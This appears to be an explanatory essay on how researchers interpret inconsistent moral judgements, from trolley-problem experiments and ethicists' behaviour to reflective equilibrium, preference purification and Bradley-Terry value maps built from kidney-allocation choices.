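Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant relationship in one group but not the other doesn't show that the two relationships differ. When they combined the groups and tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point but noted that this test had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They maintained that the group with real mice was large enough by itself because, by their calculation, it had a 97 per cent chance of revealing a relationship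 as strong as the one in the imagined version.

This defence seems too confident. The odds ratio of 1.35 and its test statistic imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes both 1, which would mean no relationship, and 2.14, the odds ratio from the imagined version. The estimate is uncertain partly because only about 30 students did not press the button, which left little variation to predict.

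Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the researchers had used the ratings. Students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal to sacrifice separately, but the real decision was a choice between the two. Plunkett and Greene therefore subtracted one rating from the other. The resulting score predicted the real choice weakly (p = 0.077), and a Bayesian analysis gave no evidence for or against a relationship. Bostyn and Roets replied that the subtraction discards information, because a student who approves of both options can get the same score as one who disapproves of both. They added that even if there was a small relationship, hypothetical answers would be of little use for predicting behaviour.

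The timing also differed between the groups. The students who only imagined the mice seem to have gone straight from the ratings to the choice, while the others waited at least a week. Some answers to the same dilemma change within a week, so the ratings would probably have predicted the choices of the group that waited less well even if those choices had been imaginary too. A fairer comparison would make both groups wait equally long.

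More broadly, Plunkett and Greene object that trolley dilemmas were never meant to predict what individuals do. They think the dilemmas are most useful for revealing mental processes that people share, such as those that lead people to judge the Switch and Push cases differently. That may be a good defence of using the dilemmas in psychology, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular person values, because the answers then have to distinguish that person from others.

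### Real shocks to people

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues later ran two studies with human targets and real shocks, involving 794 participants in total, and reported them in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025). Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered a series of hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later, they met three people wearing electrodes, who were working with the researchers. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third by pressing a button on that person's shoulder. The first study varied how close participants were to the targets, and the second varied the targets' gender. Neither made a significant difference to what participants chose.

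This time, hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. The researchers describe the relationship as moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls it "only very modest". Either way, the answers gave some indication of what a person would do, but not enough to replace observing it. It is therefore more likely that the mouse experiment missed a weak relationship than that none existed.

Some of this predictive power may last for years. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered six imaginary trolley problems four or five years earlier. In the new version, the trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and the person deciding could not lose their own. People who had always chosen the smaller loss in the imaginary problems were about 13 percentage points more likely to always choose it in the new ones. But some of the new scenarios were easy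 because one track was empty. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and could have been due to chance.

### A reversal that made sense

In the experiments with human targets, participants watched the shocks and then had to make the same choice again about the same people. About a third of them reversed their decision. A researcher who saw only the choices and assumed that everyone had a fixed preference could explain this with an error rate of about 21 per cent per choice. Bostyn writes that people's first decision did not help predict their second. This could be true even though only a third switched, if one option was much more popular. For example, if 80 per cent of people redirected the shock each time and their two choices were unrelated, 32 per cent would switch.

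The participants' reasons suggest a different explanation. Most of those who switched wanted to spread the harm fairly. The totals over both rounds show what was at stake:

| The participant's two choices | Shocks to each of the pair | Shocks to the third person | Total shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects both times | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Redirects once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Never redirects | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A participant who cares only about the total number of shocks should redirect the shock twice, and one who refuses to actively harm anyone should never redirect it. Someone who redirects it in only one round accepts one more shock than necessary so that nobody suffers twice. Her two choices follow from a single view about how to share a burden, though they look inconsistent if we treat each round as a separate problem. One participant explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I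 had done before."

The hypothetical dilemmas would not have revealed that some participants cared about fairness over time, because a story about a single runaway trolley gives people no reason to consider who has already suffered. These participants had not misreported their principles, since this concern was irrelevant to the question they had answered.

People who made the same choice also gave different reasons for it. Some participants thought being shocked with others was less distressing than being shocked alone, which is a reason to spare the single person. Others wanted to leave the outcome to fate because they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. The usual scoring would count both groups' choices as refusals to do harm, although the first group was trying to reduce suffering.

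These explanations need checking, since the Swedish survey with reversed statements showed that people can sincerely defend answers they never gave. A third round with three new targets could help check them. None of the new targets would have received a shock yet, so a participant who had switched to be fair should return to her first choice. If her choices had varied at random, changing the targets should make no difference.

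### Ethics professors

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether ethicists have smaller gaps between their words and deeds than other professors do, as they should if such gaps come mainly from not having thought enough about morality. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity and answering students' emails. For some of these, they could also compare professors' reports with direct evidence of their behavior.

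Ethicists held stricter views on some issues but did not clearly behave better on any of them. For example, 60 per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not significantly different from the share in the other groups.

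Those percentages don't show that any individual ethicist broke her own principle. The 37 per cent who ate meat could all have belonged to the 40 per cent who did not think it was bad. To find inconsistency, one has to compare each person's views with their own conduct. When Schwitzgebel and Rust did this, they found that ethicists showed the closest match of the three groups between views and behaviour on voting, but the weakest on charitable giving.

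In a 2019 paper, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again reported behaving no better than other academics on most issues except vegetarianism, where they held stricter views and reported acting on them. Thinking about ethics professionally may therefore affect conduct on some issues, but people who already avoid meat for moral reasons may also be more likely to become ethicists.

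The professors who thought eating meat was bad but ate it anyway may not have been weak-willed. Schwitzgebel has suggested that many people aim to be about as good as their peers, rather than good by an absolute standard. Someone with that aim can sincerely say that eating meat is bad and still eat it when her colleagues do. Her full principle would be that she ought to avoid it only if most people around her avoid it too. An interviewer could test this by asking what she would do if all her colleagues became vegetarians.

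### When observers call it hypocrisy

In their 2023 review, Effron and Helgason argue that people call a gap between someone's words and deeds hypocrisy only if they think the person is getting an undeserved moral benefit, such as appearing more virtuous than they are. The preacher Ted Haggard fits this account, because his public condemnations gave him moral standing that his private conduct undermined. A doctor who smokes and tells her patients not to may seem inconsistent, but she gains little moral credit from the advice.

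Experiments by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, published in 2017 as *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, support the same conclusion. People thought more favourably of someone who condemned a kind of misconduct and secretly engaged in it if that person admitted to sometimes doing it. The admission removed the false impression that the condemnation had created, but it did not make the person's words and deeds any more consistent.

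Accusations of hypocrisy are therefore a poor measure of inconsistency. If the kidney respondent praised equal treatment in public to improve her reputation, her colleagues might call her a hypocrite after a single vote against a drinker. But if she admitted that she found the principle hard to follow, they might forgive many such votes.

People can also judge the same act differently depending on who did it. In *The duality of virtue* (2008), Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno asked participants to divide two tasks, one short and easy and the other long and tedious, between themselves and a stranger. Participants could assign the tasks themselves or let a computer decide at random. Those who gave themselves the easy task rated their behaviour as fairer than other participants rated the same behaviour in a stranger. This difference disappeared when people had to remember a string of digits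 while making the judgement.

That result suggests that people may at first judge their own selfish acts as harshly as anyone else's, and then use mental effort to excuse them. But a person may also have good reason to judge herself more leniently, such as knowing that she was ill or had promised to be somewhere else.

An interviewer could test the kidney respondent for a double standard by describing an anonymous committee member who stated the same principle and cast the same votes as she did. If she condemned this person but excused herself, the interviewer could ask her what the difference was. If she could not name one, her verdicts would be inconsistent under the principle that like cases deserve like judgements. She would still have to decide whether she had been too harsh on the stranger or too easy on herself.

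## What researchers do with inconsistent answers

In most surveys, researchers can't ask respondents to explain conflicting answers, so they have to decide for themselves how to handle them. Each of the usual methods makes a different assumption about the respondent.

| Policy | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|
| Delete her answers | Someone who fails a test of rationality has told us nothing useful about her values |
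| Treat deviations as random error | She has one stable set of weights and applies it imperfectly |
| Set a threshold and ask again | Small inconsistencies are harmless, and she can correct large ones |
| Repair the answers by calculation | Most of her answers are right, or her errors roughly cancel out |
| Seek reflective equilibrium | Neither her principles nor her judgements always take priority |
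| Reconstruct her "true" preferences | Mistakes hide a consistent ranking that she already has |

### Deleting people who fail a test

Health economists often run discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, such as clinics with different fees and waiting times. Some of these surveys include a question in which one option is obviously better. In a survey about who should get a kidney, two patients might be identical except that A would gain ten more years of life than B. Researchers might delete all the answers of anyone who picked B.

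Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, advise caution about deleting responses that seem irrational. Earlier studies had excluded people who did not prefer more of a good thing, and people with lexicographic preferences, who decide by the feature that matters most to them and look at the others only to break a tie. Lancsar and Louviere doubt that all the responses labelled "irrational" are, though they do not claim that every response is rational. Deleting them may remove valid preferences and leave a sample that no longer represents the population. It also leaves less data, which makes the estimates less precise.

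This argument is even stronger for moral surveys, where a lexicographic preference may be a firm principle. In the war dilemma, for example, a researcher who excluded participants for always choosing the same extreme would report the remaining participants' values as if they were everyone's.

It can also be hard to tell who has such a preference. *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments* examined what people wanted from out-of-hours care by family doctors. It found that 45 per cent of respondents had a dominant preference, and it analysed their answers separately instead of deleting them. One method of identifying these preferences classified 58 per cent of people as deciding by whether the doctor seemed to listen, although some of them did not rank listening as the most important feature. People can also seem to have a dominant preference only because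 the survey never offers them enough of anything else to change their minds.

A single test question is also a poor way to catch careless respondents. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people guess throughout, and the other 900 click on the wrong patient 5 per cent of the time. Excluding everyone who fails the question would remove only about 50 of the 100 guessers, along with about 45 people who were paying attention.

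Some health survey researchers exclude people who fail a consistency test, while others keep everyone and check whether excluding those who failed would change the results. The second approach is safer because readers can see how much the results depend on the exclusions. *Rationalising the 'irrational'* describes another check, in which respondents thought aloud as they chose so that researchers could compare their reasoning with their test results. Failing an attention check, such as an instruction to click on the left-hand option, is easier to defend as grounds for exclusion because no moral view would explain it.

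### Treating deviations as random error

An alternative to deleting odd answers is to use a model that expects some of them. In random utility theory, which Lancsar and Louviere suggest may be able to cope with apparently irrational responses, the value of an option to a person has two parts. One part, V, depends on the features that the survey describes, and the other varies at random. In the most common version, the probability that she picks patient A over patient B is:

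P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, she picks A 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95 per cent. Picking B is then unlikely but not a contradiction. The model also predicts more reversals when the scores are close, which matches the results of the repeated kidney surveys.

However, this model cannot separate how much a person cares from how noisy her answers are. If the kidney respondent's weights and the random part of her valuations both doubled, she would make the same choices with the same probabilities. If she gets tired and answers more randomly, her estimated weights all shrink, as if she cared less about everything.

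The random part also includes whatever the survey left out. She may sometimes pass over a patient because she suspects he has nobody to look after him at home. The model treats this as noise, though she would call it a reason. It would also treat a real cycle in her preferences as noise, because it assumes that one set of scores underlies all her choices.

### Setting a threshold and asking again

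In the 1970s the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process. People using it rate how many times more important one consideration is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose a respondent says years of life gained matter three times as much as waiting time, and waiting time matters three times as much as drinking. To be consistent, she should say years of life gained matter nine times as much as drinking.

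Saaty measured how far a set of answers falls short of this standard:

CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

CR = CI / RI

Here n is the number of considerations. The analyst puts the answers in a square table, and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger when they are not. CI is the consistency index, and RI is the average consistency index for tables of random answers, which Saaty put at 0.58 for three considerations. The consistency ratio, CR, is therefore 0 for perfectly consistent answers and about 1 for answers no more consistent than random ones. Analysts usually accept a ratio of up to 0.1 and otherwise ask the person to reconsider.

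The ratio measures how close the respondent's third answer is to the product of the first two, which is different from whether her answers are transitive. If she answers 3, 3 and 4 instead of 3, 3 and 9, her ratio is 0.06 and she passes. If she answers 3, 3 and 3, it is 0.12 and she has to reconsider, even though she has ranked the considerations in the same order. But if she says that years of life matter twice as much as waiting time, and that drinking matters as much as each of them, she passes with a ratio of 0.05, even though no ranking could explain those answers.

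The scale can also cause people to fail the consistency check. Someone who answers 5 and 5 would need to answer 25 to be consistent, but the highest possible answer is 9, and even that gives a ratio just above 0.1.

The cut-off of 0.1 is a convention, so a ratio of 0.12 doesn't show a mistake the way a flat contradiction does. Asking again can help, since people corrected many of their choices between gambles when they saw a rule they had broken. But respondents who must get below 0.1 to finish the survey may just try numbers until one works. It would be better to show them which answers conflict, let them keep those answers, and record when they do.

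### Repairing the answers by calculation

When nobody can ask the respondent again, an analyst can look for the largest consistent set of her answers. For her ten choices between Ana, Ben, Cal, Dot and Eve, that means dropping only her choice of Eve over Ben.

This method works well if she made a few isolated slips, but it doesn't determine which repair to use when several are the same size. If she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, dropping any one of the three choices removes the cycle, and each repair ranks a different option first.

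If she also says how strongly she prefers each option, the analyst can use a least-squares fit. Suppose she prefers A to B by 2 points, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1. The fit finds the scores a, b and c that make this sum as small as possible:

(a − b − 2)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 1)²

For any three scores, the differences a − b, b − c and c − a add up to zero. Her answers add up to 5, so the best fit subtracts an equal share, 5/3, from each. That leaves A ahead of B by 1/3, B ahead of C by 1/3, and A ahead of C by 2/3, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

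Her answers give the ranking very little support. Their squares add up to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The circular part accounts for 3 × (5/3)² = 25/3 of this total, or about 93 per cent, and the ranking explains only the other 7 per cent. The next table keeps her first two answers and changes the third.

| Her answer about A and C | Gap between neighbours in the fitted ranking | Cyclic share of the squared strength |
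|---|---|---|
| A over C by 4 | 2 | 0% |
| A over C by 1 | 1 | 33% |
| C over A by 1 | 1/3 | 93% |
| C over A by 2 | 0 | 100% |

If she preferred C to A by 3, the fitted ranking would be C, B, A, so changing one answer by two points would reverse the order. An analyst can reveal this instability by publishing the cyclic share along with the ranking A, B, C, which hides it on its own. In 2011 Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues described a general version of the calculation, called HodgeRank, which also works for larger sets of options when some comparisons are missing.

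A least-squares fit suits errors that are equally likely to go either way, and her answers don't look much like that. If all three were random numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero, the cyclic share would average a third and would reach 93 per cent only about 4 per cent of the time. She may have thought about a different feature in each pair, as people seem to do in Larry Temkin's examples. Three answers are too few to be sure, but if the cycle came back in another session, averaging the two sessions would only describe it more precisely and still wouldn't produce a ranking that she holds.

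### Reflective equilibrium

All of these repairs use only the answers a person has already given. Philosophers usually want her to reconsider her judgements and principles together, although John Rawls's first proposal, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), started by filtering the judgements. He looked for principles that would reproduce the considered judgements of competent judges. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, is willing to reconsider her opinions and can imagine what each interest means to the people who have it.

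Researchers reason in a circle when they delete everyone who violates a theory of choice and then report that the theory fits the remaining respondents. Rawls avoided this problem by refusing to define competent judges by the principles they use or the verdicts they give. If he had defined competence that way, agreement among competent judges would have been no evidence for the principles.

The judgements also have to pass seven tests. Among other things, the judge must feel certain and must not decide by deliberately applying a principle, because the judgement could not then be used to test that principle. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and competent judges must decide similar cases the same way at other times. Few answers from the kidney surveys would pass, because the patients were imaginary and, on the controversial pairs, people often disagreed with one another and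 with their own earlier answers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls treated even firm convictions as provisional in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he allowed people to discard judgements they make with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgement likely to be rejected as people revise their views, but gives no reason to exclude it at the start. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality, without much confidence. Excluding her hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might lead her to change her mind.

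Rawls also distinguished a narrow equilibrium from a wide one. In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit her initial judgements and changes those judgements only slightly. In a wide one, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and may end up with a very different view. Daniels (1979), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, criticised the idea that a moral theory consists only of judgements and the principles that account for them. He added background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what role morality plays in society.

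For the kidney respondent, one relevant background theory would be an account of how much control people with an addiction have over their drinking. Daniels required such theories to have some independent support. Her belief that drinkers are in full control adds nothing to her case if she holds it only because she already thinks they deserve fewer kidneys. If she holds it because of research on addiction, it supports her judgement, and she would have to reconsider that judgement if the research turned out to be wrong.

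### A formal model of equilibrium

Critics have long complained that this method is too vague to apply or assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, responded with a model that a computer can run. The researcher first lists the relevant sentences and states which of them follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of principles from the same list. The model looks for the combination of commitments and theory that maximises:

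Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. Each of the other quantities equals 1 minus the square of a penalty:

- For account, the penalty is the mismatch between her commitments and what the theory implies, divided by the number of sentences on the list, where a sentence and its negation count as one. A commitment that the theory contradicts or does not imply adds 1 to the mismatch, and an implication on which she has no view adds 0.3.
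- For systematicity, the penalty is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory, including the principles themselves.
- For faithfulness, the penalty is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences on the list.

A small version of the kidney respondent's problem needs four sentences: past behaviour should never count, drinking should count, ignoring medical treatment should count, and past crimes should count. The first sentence rules out the other three. Suppose that she accepts the first two sentences and rejects the last two. Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their own examples. With those weights, three possible outcomes score as follows:

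| Outcome | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the principle and stops counting drinking | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.994 |
| She keeps both, with the principle as her theory | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.978 |
| She drops the principle and adopts her three other verdicts as separate principles | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.856 |

The first outcome scores highest of any combination. If the weights for account and faithfulness are swapped, the second scores highest, and the model's recommendation is that she keep her contradiction.

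Beisbart and colleagues' model favours the principle over her judgement about drinking because one principle is tidier than three. They acknowledge that the model ignores how firmly she holds either, and say that this would be easy to add. The omission matters when describing her values, since she may be much surer about drinking than about a principle she had never examined.

The result also depends on which principles the researcher lists. Suppose the list includes a fifth sentence saying that drinking should count but nothing else in a patient's past should. This single principle implies all three of her verdicts on particular kinds of behaviour. It ties with "never" because each requires her to reverse one commitment, and the model counts principles without measuring how complicated each one is.

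To find an equilibrium, the model alternates between picking the best theory for the current commitments and picking the best commitments for that theory, until neither changes. This process always ends, because the score Z never falls and the number of combinations is finite. Beisbart and colleagues tested it on 500 random sets of initial commitments, using a list of seven sentences. It reached the highest possible score in 95 per cent of cases. Of those, 75 per cent were full equilibria, in which the person accepts everything the theory implies and nothing else.

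Later tests on larger problems gave more mixed results. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compared four versions of the model using lists of 12 to 18 sentences. All four were good at removing inconsistencies and preserving consistency, particularly when account had more weight than faithfulness. But full equilibria were rather rare, and no version was best overall. Performance depended heavily on the weights and the problem.

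Real arguments are also much larger. Freivogel and Cacean mention a 25-sentence reconstruction of a well-known article on the trolley problem. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence, so the original model would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets of commitments every time it revised them. Versions that change one sentence at a time are faster, but they can miss the best outcome.

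*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model and finds that a community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria, even when each member is guaranteed to reach one. That is a problem for anyone who hopes the method will lead everyone to the same moral theory. It matters less for describing one person's values, because people who start with different values may reasonably reach different equilibria. Ties like the one between the two kidney principles are more worrying, because the model breaks them at random, so the same person could end up with either view.

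A computer that runs the model for the respondent is in effect another repair algorithm. It may show her which combinations of principles and judgements are consistent, but it can't determine whether she finds any of them convincing.

### Whether people have "true" preferences

Many economists hope to recover the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe several versions of this approach and criticise it.

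A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risky treatments conflict. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed that the doctor fit the answers to a psychological model that includes common distortions, such as giving extra weight to losses. The doctor would then remove the distortions and choose the treatment that best fits the remaining preferences. This is practical when nobody can ask the patient, but it assumes that the extra weight on losses is a mistake. Some patients may think that losing their current health would be worse than failing to improve it.

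Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel take a more cautious approach. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of a choice, which may affect what people choose but should not affect what is best for them. In a kidney survey, the patients are the options and their order on the screen is an ancillary condition. The analyst deletes choices made under suspect conditions, which impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. The analyst then ranks patient A above patient B if the remaining choices favour A under all conditions, and leaves the two unranked if the choices vary with the conditions.

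This approach deletes particular choices instead of whole respondents, and the reason for each deletion does not depend on what the person chose. But it can leave many pairs unranked. Someone also has to decide which conditions are irrelevant, and respondents and researchers may disagree about that.

Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no true preference to recover. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to part with it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, typically valued it at $3.12. This difference in the question doesn't seem to justify doubling the mug's value, but the results don't show whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low.

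Infante and colleagues' main argument uses an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Defenders of purification would attribute this to limits in Joe's attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has none of these limits but shares all of Joe's feelings. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still find that nothing determines which is better overall. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination, which changes with the display as Joe's does. Joe's choices may therefore also change with the display without any mistake on his part.

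They conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" inside each person, whose complete and consistent preferences would show if psychology did not interfere. No one has explained how this agent would arrive at those preferences. Even the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification they examine, denies that sound reasoning requires a person to rank every pair of options.

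*The econ within or the econ above* defends a form of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent. It bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how well she reasons. An analyst could then ask which preferences would be coherent without imagining a flawless reasoner inside her. That seems to answer the complaint about psychology, but not the one about the mugs, since either price would be coherent if the student stuck to it.

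*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the problem as an impossibility result based on four axioms. Under one axiom, what is best for a person should not depend on the context. Under another, her own choices should determine what is best for her. If her choices change with the context, these two axioms conflict, and an analyst has to give up one of them.

The objection applies most clearly to closely balanced options. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for the same energy. The kidney respondent makes a similar mistake if she picks a patient because she misread how long he would live, and correcting her answer doesn't require a theory of her inner self. But there may be nothing to correct if she goes back and forth between two patients whose claims seem equally strong.

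In *Which Choices Merit Deference?* (2023), the economist João Ferreira proposes relying on "confirmed choices", the ones people say they would want to repeat. This approach is close to Gilboa's test of rationality, and the analyst does not need to know in advance which conditions distort a choice. A person might confirm a choice that varies with context, or reject one that fits her ranking.

Asking a respondent to confirm her choices can also produce errors. The Swedish survey showed that people will endorse answers they never gave, so she needs to see an accurate record of her choices. She may also confirm the choice she sees first, or the one that fits the wording in front of her. An interviewer could show her both wordings and both choices, vary the order between respondents, and let her reject both choices. If she confirms one, the analyst can use it and set the other aside. If she would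 be content to repeat both, the analyst should leave those two patients unranked.

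## Inferring a person's values from choices

After the respondent in the kidney example has confirmed or withdrawn her conflicting answers, an analyst still has only a list of her choices between patients. To predict her choices between new patients, or to tell her what her answers have in common, the analyst needs a value map, which is an explicit representation of one person's values and their relative importance, usually a set of weights.

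### From choices to weights

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It uses the random utility formula given earlier, in which the respondent's choice depends on the gap between two patients' scores. If a score is a weighted sum of the patient's features, the model is a logistic regression on the differences between the patients:

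log(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ w × (a − b)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that she picks patient A or patient B. Each feature has a weight w, and a and b are its values for patients A and B. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when she is equally likely to pick either patient.

Suppose her weights are 0.8 for each dependent and −0.3 for each daily drink. Patient A has two dependents and had four drinks a day before falling ill. Patient B has no dependents and did not drink. The log-odds that she picks A are 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.4, so the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or 60 per cent. If A had drunk six a day instead, the log-odds would be −0.2 and the chance 45 per cent.

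In practice, the analyst knows her choices and has to find the weights. A computer starts with trial weights and calculates the probability of each choice she made. In this example, that probability is 0.60 if she picked A and 0.40 if she picked B. The computer multiplies the probabilities for all her choices and adjusts the weights until the product is as large as possible.

### From weights to a map

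The ratio of two weights shows how much of one factor offsets a unit of the other. Here 0.8 / 0.3 is about 2.7, so one dependent offsets about 2.7 daily drinks. Ratios are also more reliable than the weights themselves, because random answering shrinks all the weights by roughly the same proportion.

Each weight depends on the units of its feature, so the weights alone do not show which feature matters most. If the survey counted drinks per week instead of per day, the weight for drinking would be about −0.04, although her values would be the same. One solution is to multiply each weight by the feature's range. If patients have up to four dependents and up to four daily drinks, dependents can move the log-odds by up to 3.2 and drinks by up to 1.2. The map could then show dependents with 73 per cent of the total and drinking with 27 per cent, provided that it also states the ranges.

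According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model identifies only differences in value, and only for the kinds of comparisons in the data. Adding ten points to every patient's score would not change any prediction. If no patient in the data had more than four drinks a day, the score for a patient who had twelve would be a guess.

### How many choices one map needs

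A map should also show how uncertain each weight is. The table gives typical 95 per cent intervals for a respondent whose true weights are 0.8 and −0.3, assuming the model is correct and the survey draws both features at random from zero to four. Her true chance of picking patient A is 60 per cent, and the last column gives the interval for that chance.

| Choices | Weight per dependent | Weight per daily drink | Chance of picking A |
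|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.37 to 1.23 | −0.63 to 0.03 | 27% to 86% |
| 240 | 0.59 to 1.01 | −0.47 to −0.13 | 43% to 75% |
| 960 | 0.69 to 0.91 | −0.38 to −0.22 | 51% to 68% |

After 60 choices, the interval for drinking still includes zero, so the analyst could not rule out that she ignores drinking. Reporting only the estimate of 60 per cent would also mislead readers into thinking she finds the two patients nearly equal, when the data are compatible with a strong preference for either one. A map of her values would be more accurate if it marked such pairs as undecided.

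Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many choices, and adding features usually widens the intervals. The kidney surveys described earlier had 60 choices per session, with up to eight features. That is enough to find a person's strongest priorities, but measuring fine trade-offs between lesser ones probably takes several hundred.

More choices help less if the respondent does not notice everything on the screen. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". A respondent who picks each of two patients half the time may think their claims are equally strong, or may keep overlooking the line about the risk of rejection. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in value. In Xing's model, halving the attention people give to a difference roughly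 quadruples the number of answers needed to detect which option they value more.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a respondent would, on reflection, rank patient A first, B second and C third. In the survey, she picks A over B and A over C 60 per cent of the time each, but she picks B over C 88 per cent of the time because the difference between them is easy to see. If the survey shows each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. The map then puts B first, even though she picks A over each of the others more often than not, and collecting more answers would not correct the error. An analyst can catch it by checking the fitted scores against the raw results for each pair.

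### Choosing the next question

Since respondents get tired, many researchers use active learning, in which a program picks each question based on the answers so far. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. The first picks the pair of options that the current model scores closest together. The second, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many sets of weights that fit the answers so far and picks the comparison whose answer would narrow them down the most.

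The two methods can select different pairs. Two identical patients are as close as possible, but the respondent's choice between them would reveal nothing about her weights. After 60 choices, some plausible weights strongly favour A and others strongly favour B, so the Bayesian method would select a pair like A and B instead.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people with known weights and compared both methods with questions picked at random. Each simulated person answered between 5 and 50 questions about patients with 3 to 15 features. When the simulated people followed fixed weights without error, both methods learned faster than random questions. The researchers then broke the assumptions:

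- **Changing values.** Some simulated people changed their weights partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, or worse, because their questions depended on answers that were out of date.
- **Rules instead of weights.** Some people followed "if-then" rules, while the program assumed weights. With few features, active learning was about as accurate as random questions or less so. With many, the Bayesian method had a marginal advantage.
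- **Missing information.** When people relied on features that the program did not know about, accuracy fell and the advantage of active learning shrank.
- **Noise.** If people had fixed weights and made errors mainly on close comparisons, the Bayesian method still helped. If their weights varied from one question to the next, active learning had almost no advantage.

A program that assumes a person weighs factors asks the questions most useful for estimating those weights, and these may never reveal that the person is following a rule. It also tends to ask about close comparisons, where real people's answers are least stable. The simulations suggest that the Bayesian method can cope with unstable answers, but simulated people do not get tired or discover new reasons as they go. A sensible precaution is to mix in some random questions and check the model's predictions against the answers.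 The researchers also suggest letting the program consider a wider range of models from the start.

### What people said in the kidney interviews

Whether weights are a good assumption depends on how people decide. To find out, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. They asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee as a community member to design new rules for allocating kidneys.

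Participants first said which features of a patient should and should not count. They then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their reasoning. The first pair was tailored to each participant. Its patients differed in only two features, both of which the participant had said should count, and each feature favoured a different patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the earlier kidney study in which many people had changed their answers. Participants disagreed on both of these pairs, with 14 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

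Some participants reasoned in a way that resembles a weighted sum. Four gave each patient points for favourable features, and one of them counted three points against two, then added that dependents and years of life mattered more. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that weighting features best matched their own approach. But they could only say which features weighed more and couldn't give precise numbers.

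Other explanations do not fit a simple sum of weighted features:

| What some participants did | What the additive model assumes |
|---|---|
| Treated one dependent and several dependents as the same | Each extra dependent adds the same amount |
| Counted dependents only if the patient or the children were young | The weight of one feature does not depend on another |
| Ignored small differences in waiting time | Every difference counts, however small |
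| Ignored a difference once both patients had passed some threshold | Only the difference between the patients matters |

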